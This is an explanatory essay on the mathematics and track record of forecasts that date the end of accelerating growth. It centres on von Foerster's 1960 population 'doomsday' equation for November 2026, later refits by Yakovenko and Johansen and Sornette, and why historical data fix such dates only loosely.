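# Dating the end of accelerating growth: the methods and record of endpoint forecasts

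## What it means to date the end of accelerating growth

In November 1960, *Science* published a calculation that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) derived the date by fitting an equation to estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ, and made it conditional on the population continuing to grow as it had over those two thousand years. Because nobody could ever count an infinite population, it is less clear what a forecaster is claiming by naming such a day than the precise date suggests.

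The calculation is one of a family of forecasts about accelerating growth, which mathematicians also call super-exponential growth. In this kind of growth, the percentage rate rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Population, economic output and some technologies have all grown this way for a while. None of them can do so for ever, so forecasters have tried to work out the year in which the acceleration must stop, here called the end date. The result depends on which equation they choose and what they count as an end.

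### Doubling times and three growth equations

The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to become twice as large. For steady growth, it is roughly 70 divided by the yearly percentage rate, so a quantity growing at 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years. Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023) reports that the human population took nearly seven centuries to double from a quarter of a billion, in the early ninth century, to half a billion in the middle of the sixteenth, but only 37 years, from 1950 to 1987, to double from 2.5 to 5 billion. In the UN projections it uses, the doubling time rises back to about a century for the doubling that ends in the 2080s.

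Three equations cover most of the forecasts. In each, N is the size of the quantity, t is time, and dN/dt is the rate at which N changes.

Exponential growth follows

dN/dt = rN, with the solution N = N₀e^(rt).

Here N₀ is the starting size and r is a fixed rate. Twice as many people have twice as many children, so the percentage growth rate and the doubling time, 0.693/r, stay constant.

Logistic growth adds a ceiling, K:

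dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

The term in brackets is close to 1 while N is small and shrinks to zero as N approaches K. The usual justification is that more individuals in the same space compete harder for food and fall more easily to predators. Von Foerster and his co-authors mention fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes as populations that the curve fits reasonably well. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against time. Yearly increments grow until N reaches half of K, the inflection point, and then shrink. The percentage growth rate falls from the start, so a logistic curve never accelerates in the sense defined above, even when it climbs most steeply.

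Hyperbolic growth turns the effect of crowding round:

dN/dt = cN², with the solution N = 1/(c(t_c − t)).

The percentage rate is now cN, so it rises in proportion to the population. The 1960 paper's reason for trying such an equation was that people, unlike fruit flies, communicate. They can form coalitions against nature, and larger coalitions may be more effective. As t approaches the constant t_c, the critical time, the denominator goes to zero and N goes to infinity, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

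Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out that if population N grows hyperbolically, 1/N falls in a straight line that reaches zero at the critical time. This makes the critical time easy to find by extending the line on a graph. Using population data from 1700 to 2000, he gets 2030.

### How shrinking doubling times add up to a date

The same result follows from doubling times alone, without calculus. Suppose that a population takes 100 years to double, then 50 years to double again, then 25, then 12.5, each doubling taking half as long as the last. The total time is

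100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + ... = 200 years.

There are infinitely many doubling times, but their sum never exceeds 200 years. After ten doublings, the population is 1,024 times its original size and 199.8 years have passed. The infinitely many doublings that remain must all fit into the last ten weeks.

This is the hyperbolic equation in another form. On a hyperbola, the population doubles whenever the time left before t_c halves, so the doubling time is always half the time left. The annual growth rate is one divided by the number of years left, which gives 0.5 per cent with 200 years to go, 1 per cent with 100 and 10 per cent with ten. Because the growth rate depends only on the time left, fitting the curve to data yields a calendar year for t_c. The equation has to fail for human beings before that year, because the doubling time becomes shorter than a pregnancy. In the series above, the ninth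 doubling takes less than five months.

Accelerating growth does not always imply an end date. If the nth doubling of a population takes 100/n years, successive doublings take 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20 years, and the growth rate rises without limit. But the total time also rises without limit. The first four doublings take 208 years, and with enough further doublings the total exceeds any given number of years. The population becomes enormous but is finite in every year. A forecaster who had seen only the first two doublings, of 100 and 50 years, could not have told this series from one in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, which ends after 200 years.

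Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* follows earlier work by Aghion and colleagues in distinguishing two kinds of growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises for ever but output does not become infinite at any date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Researchers disagree about how easily a real process could be Type II. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) concluded that in current models even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. The algebra gives this some support, because any equation of the form dN/dt = cN^(1+ε) diverges at a finite date if ε is greater than zero, however small. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord argues that divergence is harder to achieve than models inspired by economics imply, because each cycle of a feedback loop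 takes time, and growth can diverge at a finite date only if that time falls rapidly towards zero. He also thinks researchers have neglected growth that is faster than exponential but does not diverge at a finite date.

### Why an exponential has no end date and no knee

An exponential curve grows without limit, but its value is finite in every year, so its equation has no t_c to solve for.

Exponential growth also has no "knee", the bend at which it supposedly stops being slow and shoots upwards. A bend does appear on a chart, but its position depends on where the chart ends. A quantity that doubles every 35 years doubles ten times between 1650 and 2000 and gains half of its final height after 1965, so a chart of those years appears to bend somewhere in the twentieth century. A chart of the same quantity from 1550 to 1900, with the vertical axis rescaled to fit, looks identical, but its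 bend falls a hundred years earlier. The charts match because shifting the curve sideways by s years multiplies it by a constant, e^(r(t+s)) = e^(rs) × e^(rt), and rescaling the vertical axis undoes the multiplication. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the whole curve is a straight line.

A forecaster can still get a year out of an exponential by choosing a level L and calculating when the curve will pass it, which is ln(L/N₀)/r years from the start. Many dated forecasts about computers work this way. But the date then depends on the choice of L, which the growth data do not supply. Doubling L postpones the date by one doubling time, and raising it a thousandfold postpones it by about ten.

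### Why the three curves look alike at first

For small N the logistic equation is almost the exponential one, since 1 − N/K is almost 1. When a population is at a tenth of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate is only a tenth lower than it would be with no ceiling. Growth that is faster than exponential can also look exponential at first. Yakovenko studies an equation with both a linear and a squared term, dN/dt = N/T + N²/C, where T and C are constants. While N is small, the squared term hardly matters and the solution looks exponential, but it later diverges at a definite date. A pure hyperbola never has an exponential phase, but it resembles an exponential over any period that is short compared with the time left before it diverges, because its percentage growth rate changes little over that period.

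The table compares three quantities that start at 1 and initially grow by 0.5 per cent a year. The logistic one has a ceiling of 10, and the hyperbolic one has its critical time in year 200.

| Years elapsed | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 150 | 2.04 | 2.12 | 4.00 |
| 190 | 2.42 | 2.59 | 20.0 |
| 400 | 5.06 | 7.39 | none |

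After twenty years the three curves differ by less than one per cent. Historical figures are far too imprecise to reveal such a gap. The population estimates in the 1960 paper, for example, scatter by about 7 per cent around the curve that fits them best. In this example the hyperbola takes some 65 years to rise 7 per cent above the exponential. The logistic curve diverges even more slowly, and after 150 years it is only 4 per cent below the exponential. Yet by then the hyperbola is fifty years from infinity, while the logistic curve will level off at a ceiling and the exponential will keep growing indefinitely.

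### Four things that forecasters call the end

World population is a good case for separating the meanings of "the end of accelerating growth", because demographers have measured it long enough to date the end under most of them.

The end of accelerating growth can mean the date at which a fitted curve goes to infinity. 13 November 2026 is a date of this kind, as is the 2030 that Yakovenko finds with newer data. Such a date is a property of the equation. Actual growth can follow the curve only for a time and must depart from it before that date.

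Another is the date when the growth rate peaks. This is the literal end of accelerating growth, and for world population it came in the early 1960s, at a little over 2 per cent a year. The World Bank series in FRED's *Population Growth for World* has 2.12 per cent for 1963, and other compilations differ by a year or a few tenths of a point. The acceleration therefore ended within about three years of the *Science* paper, more than six decades before the date in its title. Few people would have noticed, because the population kept growing and has since risen by some five billion. According to Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023), the rate is now down to 0.9 per cent. Because the population is much larger, the world still gained 69 million people in 2025, about as many as in 1963. A growth rate can also stop rising and then stay level,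 in which case ordinary exponential growth replaces accelerating growth.

A forecaster may instead mean the date when the quantity itself peaks or reaches a ceiling. The UN (2024) expects world population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly by 2100. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), an Austrian newspaper report from July, gives the same figure and decade. These forecasts also change. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the probability of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from around 30 per cent a decade earlier. Yakovenko accepts that no population becomes infinite, so he rounds off his hyperbola near the critical time. This makes 2030 the date of a peak rather than a divergence, more than fifty years before the UN's peak.

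A logistic curve approaches its ceiling, K, but never reaches it. Forecasters who use one therefore have to date something else, such as the year in which the quantity passes 90 per cent of K, or the inflection point, when growth begins to slow. *Models of singularity* (2011), a survey of how writers have modelled rapid technical change, includes a version in which "singularity" means this inflection point, the historically brief passage from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one.

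Lastly, the end may be the date of a named event, such as the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. No one can identify such an event from world population counts alone, so a forecaster has to define it and then argue that a measured trend leads to it.

### Two kinds of singularity

The most common confusion in this literature is between the first and last of these meanings, because both are called singularities. A finite-time singularity is a point at which the solution of an equation goes to infinity. A technological singularity is a supposed point in history at which machine intelligence makes technical change too fast to foresee. The second term has been used loosely. The models Sandberg reviews range from conceptual sketches to detailed theories of economic growth, and they rest on several definitions.

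A finite-time singularity and the arrival of machines smarter than humans can each occur without the other. The 1960 equation has a finite-time singularity but does not include intelligent machines. A computer could also become more intelligent than its designers while every measured trend was still growing exponentially or more slowly. A reader replying to Felten's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on a Princeton University blog, made this point. He agreed that a literal singularity was unlikely, but took the word to mean the moment when machines surpass human intelligence and can build still better machines, whatever the speed of improvement.

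The two literatures have also developed largely separately. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) lists finite-time singularities that researchers had found in several fields and complains that such modelling had had almost no influence on thinking about a technological singularity. A year computed from a hyperbola is therefore not evidence about thinking machines unless someone explains why the growth of that particular quantity should depend on them.

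## The 1960 doomsday equation and its record to November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, the physicist who led the 1960 calculation, worked with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Von Foerster's field was cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines, organisms and societies. The three started from an interest in any population whose members can communicate, rather than from demography, and chose humans as the test case because human history offered the most reliable long records.

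### From coalitions to an equation

The calculation begins with dN/dt = aN, where N is the population and a is births minus deaths per person per year, which von Foerster and colleagues call productivity. In exponential growth a is fixed, and in logistic growth it falls as the population rises. They accepted the logistic version for creatures that communicate poorly and so compete in a nearly zero-sum game. In the extreme case, a human coalition includes the whole population, which then acts like a single player in a two-person game against nature. If larger coalitions play that game better, productivity rises with population.

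They cited as evidence the steady build-up of social organisation through history, the growth of cities in recent centuries and the spread of mass communication in recent decades. They did not measure any of these trends or test whether the trends had raised the growth rate. The coalition argument gave them a reason to try a particular equation, which they then compared with population data.

The equation makes productivity a power of the population, a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants. Putting this into the first equation gives

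dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

The easiest way to solve it is to follow N^(−1/k), which shrinks as the population grows. Its rate of change works out as −a₀/k, a constant, so it falls in a straight line and reaches zero at some date t₀. Turning this back into an equation for N gives

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a₀)^k.

The critical time, t₀, is the date the authors called "doomsday". K is the population one year before doomsday, when t₀ − t equals 1. The exponent k sets how steeply the curve climbs, and the growth rate in any year is k divided by the number of years left until doomsday. If k is exactly 1, the curve is the simple hyperbola.

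### The fit to 24 estimates

Von Foerster and his co-authors found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, in encyclopaedias, almanacs, UN publications and the work of earlier demographers. They used world figures because migration and local fluctuations distort regional ones, and they discarded any estimate that looked like a copy of another. According to one of their notes, they also left the year 1958 out of the calculation. They then used least squares, a method that picks the constants for which the squared gaps between curve and data add up to the smallest total. The results were:

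- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ people
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The typical gap between curve and data was about 7 per cent. The value of k is the most striking of the three because the authors left the exponent free, and the best fit was still almost exactly the simplest possible hyperbola. But nobody counted the world's people in the year 1 or the year 1000. The early figures are scholars' reconstructions, so the 7 per cent measures how closely those reconstructions follow the curve. The true populations could have been further from it.

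The authors calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They expected their own date to be accurate to within about ten years, since they had to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. That percentage compares the 69 years from 1958 to doomsday with the 1,958 years before. In population, the extrapolation ran from fewer than three billion people to infinity. The date also depends heavily on the exponent, k. An interactive chart in Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* shows a reasonable fit with doomsday around 2100 if k is 1.17.

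They also ran the formula backwards for fun. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago and a single "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, which is about eight times the age astronomers then gave the universe. They concluded that the assumption that people communicate loses its meaning in the distant past.

### How a decimal became Friday the 13th

The body of the paper puts the singularity at about AD 2027, and only the title gives an exact day. Since 0.87 of a year is 317.6 days, a literal conversion of 2026.87 gives 14 November. But a hundredth of a year is over three and a half days, so any moment between 12 and 16 November 2026 rounds to 2026.87. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, which falls on a Friday in 2026.

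In Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), a Newsweek article, Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, says, "It was a joke." Cohen points to the paper's own margin of five and a half years on either side of the date, from May 2021 to May 2032. Even that margin is too narrow for a forecast, because it reflects only scatter in the data and holds only if the equation is right.

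### Squeezed to death

Von Foerster and his co-authors did not expect population to outgrow the food supply, a fear that the economist Thomas Malthus had held around 1800 and many people shared in 1960. They argued that for more than a hundred generations, humans had either developed the technology to feed themselves or produced enough people to master their technical tasks. They expected this to hold for at least three more generations, and so concluded that their great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

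By the paper's own figures, the squeeze would come very late. With a year to go, the formula gives 179 billion people, or about 3,400 per square mile of land, the density of a suburb. With one day to go, it gives about 60 trillion, each with about two square metres of land.

The authors thought people could prevent this by building a "peoplo-stat", which would work like a thermostat for population and keep births equal to deaths. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, the birth rate would have to fall to about half its 1960 level, with families averaging just over two children.

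The paper drew wide attention. *Time* magazine wrote of von Foerster's "earnest and scholarly equations", the *New York Times* ran a story, and the comic strip *Pogo* took up the subject. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation from the 1960s to the 1980s, usually at face value. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee.

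### The critics of 1961

Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two batches of letters that *Science* published in 1961 in response to the paper. The critics included the demographer Ansley Coale and J. S. Robertson. Letter writers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". The authors stood by their mathematics and in April 1962 published a longer defence based on a distinction between projections and forecasts.

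Demographers had good reason to be hostile. Dean Spears, an economic demographer at the University of Texas, argues in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster misunderstood where population growth comes from, and that specialists at the time knew better. Growth had come from better nutrition, sanitation and an understanding of germs, which kept more children alive, rather than from families having many more children. Falling mortality can raise the growth rate only so far, because the death rate cannot go below zero.

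This objection is serious because the world's population growth rate is its birth rate minus its death rate, so it can never exceed the birth rate. In the early 1960s there were about 35 births a year for every thousand people, or 3.5 per cent. Growth in the formula passes 3.5 per cent a year in 1998. From then on, a population with the birth rate of the early 1960s could not have kept up with the curve even if nobody had died. Women would have needed to have more children and keep increasing the number every year, and the coalition argument does not explain why they would.

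### Formula against population

For each year, the table lists the population calculated from N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.990 next to a rounded UN estimate of the actual population. The last column is the growth rate that the formula implies.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Population (billions) | Formula compared with population | Growth rate in formula (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% below | 1.5% |
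| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% below | 1.9% |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 2% below | 2.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 11% above | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 56% above | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 times as large | 14.4% |

For more than thirty years, the world had more people than the doomsday formula predicted. The population reached four billion in 1974, six years early. When the mathematician James Serrin published *Is Doomsday on Target?* in *Science* in July 1975, it was about half a billion ahead of the curve. Umpleby's *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* followed in 1987, the year the population reached five billion, which the formula does not reach until late 1989. According to an abstract for a 2010 Canadian Mathematical Society meeting, the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to doomsday, but the data from 1960 to 2010 no longer supported the model. The population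 reached eight billion in 2022, about eighteen years later than the formula predicted.

Writers disagree about when the formula failed. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) reports that the economist Javier Birchenall told ABC News the figures made sense until around the 1980s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that accuracy began to falter around 1993, and Mokslas plius puts the departure around 2000. The dates differ because the formula failed on the growth rate long before it failed on the total population. The actual growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, well above the formula's 1.5 per cent, so at first the actual population pulled further ahead of the formula's. The formula's rate kept rising and caught up in the mid-1970s. Since about 1980 it has been higher than any world growth rate ever recorded. The actual population stayed ahead until about 1994, and by 2000 it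 had fallen far enough behind for the gap to be easy to see on a chart.

From 1960 to 2000, plain exponential growth matches the population totals about as well as the formula does, so the formula's fit is no evidence that growth was still accelerating. Starting with three billion people in 1960 and assuming a steady 2 per cent a year gives 4.0 billion for 1975, 5.8 billion for 1993 and 6.6 billion for 2000. That is much closer than the hyperbola for 1975, slightly worse for 1993 and better for 2000. Birchenall, in an essay that Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes, writes that hyperbolic growth "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", but those projections were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s.

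### Why growth slowed

Cohen sums up the paper's bad timing in Popular Science: "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." Nobody in 1960 could have known that the growth rate was about to peak. Death rates had fallen quickly, and birth rates in many countries had yet to follow. Once most children survived, parents tended to have fewer of them. The move to cities also lowered birth rates, because children could work on a farm but were mainly an expense in a town. Women also gained education, paid work and contraception, which demographers count among the biggest causes of the decline in birth rates.

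The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to SciTechDaily. This is almost exactly the cut that von Foerster and his co-authors wanted their peoplo-stat to achieve. The population is still growing because people live longer and the generations now having children are larger than the ones now dying.

Most of the decline came from families' own decisions. Some governments used force, notably India in its sterilisation campaigns of 1975 to 1977 and China with its one-child policy, introduced in 1979. Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen anyway.

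This evidence counts heavily against the coalition argument. Since the early 1960s the population has more than doubled and communication has improved enormously, yet the growth rate has fallen by more than half. The paper may still have been right that cooperation helps people overcome natural limits, since food production largely kept up. But it wrongly assumed that people would turn every gain into more children.

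### The date passes

In October 2026, shortly before the predicted date, *Science* published Birchenall's essay, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. According to Nautilus, he accepts the mathematics of 1960 but blames the assumption that the conditions of one period would last. By the same mistake, an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated the trends of the Neolithic, the age of early farming, would have expected the population to reach its present size by the year 1000. Birchenall ends with a joke doomsday of his own, Tuesday 5 May 3108, when the world would be empty if every country lost people at Japan's rate of 0.77 per cent a year. The calculation does not quite work as Nautilus reports it, because at that rate the population would take almost three thousand years to fall from eight billion people to one.

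How seriously von Foerster took his own date is disputed. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and says it was tongue-in-cheek. On this account, von Foerster wanted to show that fixed models are hopeless for systems that regulate themselves, and to urge people to curb population growth before physical limits did. The 1960 paper supports Rocha in part, since it makes the date conditional and ends with a call for population control. But von Foerster and his co-authors also claimed they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and they defended their mathematics at length when others attacked it, so he may have meant the growth curve seriously even if the exact day was a joke.

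When the day came, the press mostly treated it as a curiosity. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." Some reports got the method wrong. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), which summarises an Ars Technica article, calls the model exponential, although the main argument in 1960 was that the human population grows faster than exponentially.

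Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, compares the formula's predictions with the actual population and finds, as in the table above, that it did well for about three decades. He gives its prediction for doomsday as more than 200 billion people, but that is its value for the beginning of 2026. By 13 November the predicted population was in the trillions, while the UN's estimate for the year was about 8.3 billion.

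### Yakovenko's refit

The physicist Victor Yakovenko revisited the equation in 2025 with better data, covering 10,000 BCE to 2023. His graph of 1/N, which gives the critical time of 2030, is close to a straight line only from about 1800 to 2000.

Yakovenko argues that no single hyperbola describes two thousand years of population growth. In his account, population followed a much slower curve until about 1700, with its singularity in the year 3130. Around 1700 the speed of growth roughly quadrupled, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels. He supports this with the finding that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. If he is right about the earlier curve, Elizabeth I could not have predicted doomsday to within 110 years, because the data of her time would have given a date more than a thousand years too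 late.

After 2000 the points on the graph bend away from the straight line, since growth has slowed. To describe the bend, Yakovenko borrows a formula that physicists use for two curves that approach each other without crossing. In its simplest form it is

N = C/√((t_s − t)² + τ²),

where t_s is 2030, C is 263 billion person-years and τ is 32 years. A century or more before 2030, τ makes little difference and the curve is nearly a hyperbola. In 2030 itself the first term under the root is zero, so the population is C/τ, or about 8.2 billion. Yakovenko's fitted value for this peak is 8.23 billion. Afterwards the curve comes down as it went up, to 5.82 billion in 2062.

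He also argues that the rounding occurs because the time scale of growth, which keeps shrinking on a hyperbola, cannot become much shorter than a human life. In his formula, the shortest growth time is 2τ, or 64 years, which is about a human lifetime.

The peak, though, comes from how Yakovenko chose to round off the hyperbola, not from the hyperbola itself. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier proposed another rounding, in which the yearly increase peaks at the critical time and the population then levels off without falling. Kapitza put the critical time at 2007 and later at 2000. Yakovenko rejects this version because neither year agrees with the 2030 he gets from the straight line. His own formula fits the figures since 2000 better, but they all lie on the rising side of the curve, so no observation yet tests the falling side.

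### The 2030 peak against the latest figures

Yakovenko fitted his curve to World Bank data, which run slightly below the UN's, so comparing his maximum of 8.23 billion only with the UN's 2026 estimate of 8.3 billion would be unfair. The last World Bank figure he used was 8.062 billion for mid-2023. At the 2025 pace of 69 million more people a year, the World Bank series would pass 8.23 billion around the end of 2025 and reach about 8.27 billion by mid-2026. His maximum therefore already appears too low, four years before the peak he forecast.

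A miss of half a per cent would not matter much in a curve that spans three centuries, and he warns against expecting detailed accuracy. The yearly increase is a stricter test, because it depends little on the choice of data series. For the population to stop growing in 2030, the increase has to shrink quickly, and on his curve it is down to about 40 million in 2025. The actual increase was more than two-thirds larger. To reach zero by 2030, yearly births would have to fall, or yearly deaths rise, by a total of 69 million within five years. Nothing in the recent figures suggests a change of that size.

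The UN gets its much later peak by projecting each country's population by age and sex, rather than by fitting a curve to the total. Its demographers start with the number of people in each group, apply assumed rates of birth, death and migration, and move everyone forward in time. This puts the peak in the mid-2080s, and Interia's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026) dates it to 2084.

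This method has a great advantage for forecasts of the next couple of decades, because most of the people who will become parents in that time are already alive and counted. That is the main reason to trust the UN over Yakovenko about 2030. The advantage shrinks for later dates, because most of the parents of the 2080s have not been born. The demographer Peter McDonald, in comments to ABC News reported by IBTimes UK, also considers fertility difficult to predict more than about ten years ahead. In 2022 the UN expected the population to reach its highest level in the 2080s and stay there until 2100, but only two years later the first message of its report was that the population would peak and then decline.

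Yakovenko expects further revisions to bring the UN's peak closer to the present, and he may well be right about the direction. He also allows that the decline might start "a decade or two" after 2030, a delay he considers tiny on the scale of human history. But a peak in 2050 would be much harder to count as a success for his curve, which has the population falling for twenty years by then, to about seven billion.

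## Why past data fix the end date so loosely

Researchers have fitted similar curves to much the same history of world population and obtained critical times from 1980 to 2079, although the 1960 fit and Yakovenko's refit are only four years apart, at 2026 and 2030. Historical population figures are rough, and a small error in them causes a large error in the date.

### A date from two points

The simplest estimate needs only two population figures, because 1/N falls in a straight line when growth is purely hyperbolic. The world had about 1.65 billion people in 1900 and 2.5 billion in 1950. With N in billions, 1/N fell from 0.606 to 0.400 in those fifty years, or by 0.0041 a year. At that rate, it would reach zero 97 years after 1950, which puts t_c at 2047.

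Now suppose the true population in 1950 was 5 per cent higher, at 2.625 billion. The line is then steeper and reaches zero in about 2035. If the population was 5 per cent lower, it reaches zero in about 2064. An error of 125 million people in one figure therefore moves the end date 12 years earlier or 17 years later.

The calculation reduces to a short formula:

t_c = t₂ + (t₂ − t₁) × N₁/(N₂ − N₁).

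The date depends on the difference between the two populations, which is only 850 million, so an error of 125 million is 15 per cent of it. Choosing two years closer together makes the date less certain, because the same error is a larger share of a smaller difference. A longer interval helps only if growth followed a single hyperbola throughout.

The errors in the example are realistic for 1900, though somewhat too large for 1950. *A world population growth model* (Taagepera, 2014) lists published estimates from 1.564 to 1.680 billion for 1900 and from 2.499 to 2.556 billion for 1950. Depending on which estimates a forecaster picks, the two-point method gives an end date anywhere from 2029 to 2053.

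### Trial dates and straight lines

The two-point method also assumes that the exponent is exactly 1. In the more general equation, N = K/(t_c − t)^k, the exponent k is unknown as well. Taking logarithms gives

log N = log K − k log(t_c − t),

which is a straight line with slope −k if the forecaster has the right t_c. The usual procedure is to pick a trial date, say 2040, work out how many years each observation falls before it, and plot log N against the logarithm of that number. The forecaster then repeats this with other dates and looks for the straightest line.

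Johansen and Sornette (2001) used this procedure on several series in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They tried end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population, and 2040, 2050 and 2060 for gross world product and six stock indices. They found all of these dates broadly compatible with the data. For population, a later date fit recent figures better and early ones worse.

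The plot separates the dates so poorly because most of the data come from long before any of them. An observation from the year 1000 falls 1,030 years before 2030 and 1,050 years before 2050, a difference of 2 per cent. An observation from 1990 falls 40 years before 2030 and 60 years before 2050, a difference of 50 per cent. Almost all the information about the date is therefore in the last few points, and by then population growth had begun to slow.

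A change in slope can also make up for a wrong date. For the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, Johansen and Sornette's exponent rose from 1.10 to 1.25 to 1.40 as they moved the trial date from 2040 to 2050 to 2060. Because the growth rate is k divided by the number of years left, growth of 2 per cent a year fits an end date 35 years away if k is 0.7, 50 years away if k is 1, and 95 years away if k is 1.9. To choose between these dates, a forecaster has to know how the growth rate changed over time, which rough historical estimates show only imprecisely.

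Johansen and Sornette considered the results of this procedure reliable and unique, but that is true only of the exponent, and only once someone has chosen the end date. Yakovenko makes the same distinction and prefers to plot 1/N for this reason. His graph gives a definite year only because he treats the exponent as 1.

### Freeing all the constants at once

A computer can instead vary t_c, k and the other constants together to minimize the total error. Johansen and Sornette warned that such direct fits are "highly degenerate", meaning that many sets of constants fit almost equally well, with errors that differ by at most a few per cent.

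They tried the fit anyway, with an extra constant added to the equation. For population, the best fit had a critical time of 2078 and an exponent of 1.9. The exponent was almost twice the 1960 estimate, and the date was half a century later. For the two longest American stock indices, they got 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P 500. The Dow Jones series went back to 1790, though the figures before 1896 are reconstructed. They did not consider these dates very reliable, because the data fluctuated too much around the smooth curve.

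### Waves that quicken towards the end

Johansen and Sornette then proposed that the fluctuations were part of the pattern. They added a wave to the curve:

N = A + (t_c − t)^(−k) × [B + C cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)].

Here C sets the height of the wave, ω its frequency and φ its starting position. Because the cosine depends on the logarithm of the time left, the waves get shorter as t_c approaches, each shorter than the last by a factor of e^(2π/ω). Physicists call such waves log-periodic. In the best fit to population, ω was 6.3, which makes the factor about 2.7. If one crest comes 270 years before t_c, the next ones come 100, 37 and 14 years before it.

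The waves have some theoretical support, since physicists had found log-periodic patterns in the cracking of materials and in equations for the formation of black holes. They also give a second way to estimate the date, because their crests get closer together as t_c approaches. Sornette and Johansen defend the method for stock markets in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, where they argue that the waves improve the estimate of t_c considerably because the fit can "lock-in" on them.

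An end date estimated from crests can be as uncertain as one estimated from population figures. Suppose a forecaster sees crests in 1780, 1950 and 2013. The gaps are 170 and 63 years, and if they keep shrinking by the same ratio, the crests converge on 2050. Moving the middle crest to 1960 changes the end date to 2035, and moving it to 1940 changes it to 2074.

Including the waves gave a best date of 2056 for population and cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size. For the Dow Jones, Johansen and Sornette used a more elaborate formula, in which the frequency of the waves also shifts, and got 2053. They put the critical time of both population and the economy at 2052 ± 10.

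### Whether the waves earn their precision

The much smaller error is good evidence for the waves. Three extra constants would not normally reduce random errors by three-quarters, so population did rise and fall in waves around the smooth curve. But the fit has seven constants and uses only 18 population figures, just one of them from before the year 1000. The fitted curve completes about three and a half waves in two thousand years, and a plague followed by a recovery could produce one of them without any connection to a critical time. A second solution, with slightly different waves, had its critical time in 2079.

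The margin of ten years is also not a margin of error in the usual sense. Johansen and Sornette tested how stable the date was by refitting the formula after removing points from one end of the series or the other. The table shows how the date shifted when only the last year of data changed.

| Last population figure used | Fitted critical time | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
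| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

As the data were extended by thirty years, the estimated end date moved 28 years later, so it stayed about sixty years away. In the last step, adding a single figure, the six billionth person in October 1999, moved the date six years later. The range 2052 ± 10 covers the results from seven of the eight versions of the series. Johansen and Sornette left out the eighth, which ended in 1970, as discrepant. The versions share most of their data points, so their results were likely to agree.

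The forecast date moved later because the growth rate of world population had peaked, and on the fitted curve the date can come closer only if that rate keeps rising. Johansen and Sornette knew this and argued that real systems never reach a singularity, because friction and limited size smooth it out. They took the slowdown as a sign that humanity was already entering the transition. If so, the figures after 1970 belong to the transition and should not be used to fit the curve. Without them, the fit gives 2034, a result Johansen and Sornette set aside.

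The Dow Jones data fix the end date no more precisely. Johansen and Sornette kept only fits whose constants resembled those found before earlier stock-market crashes, which eliminated most of them. Five remained, with critical times of 2053, 2046, 2067, 2009 and 2007. The 2009 and 2007 fits were noticeably worse, but the fitting errors for 2053 and 2046 differed by less than 0.01 per cent.

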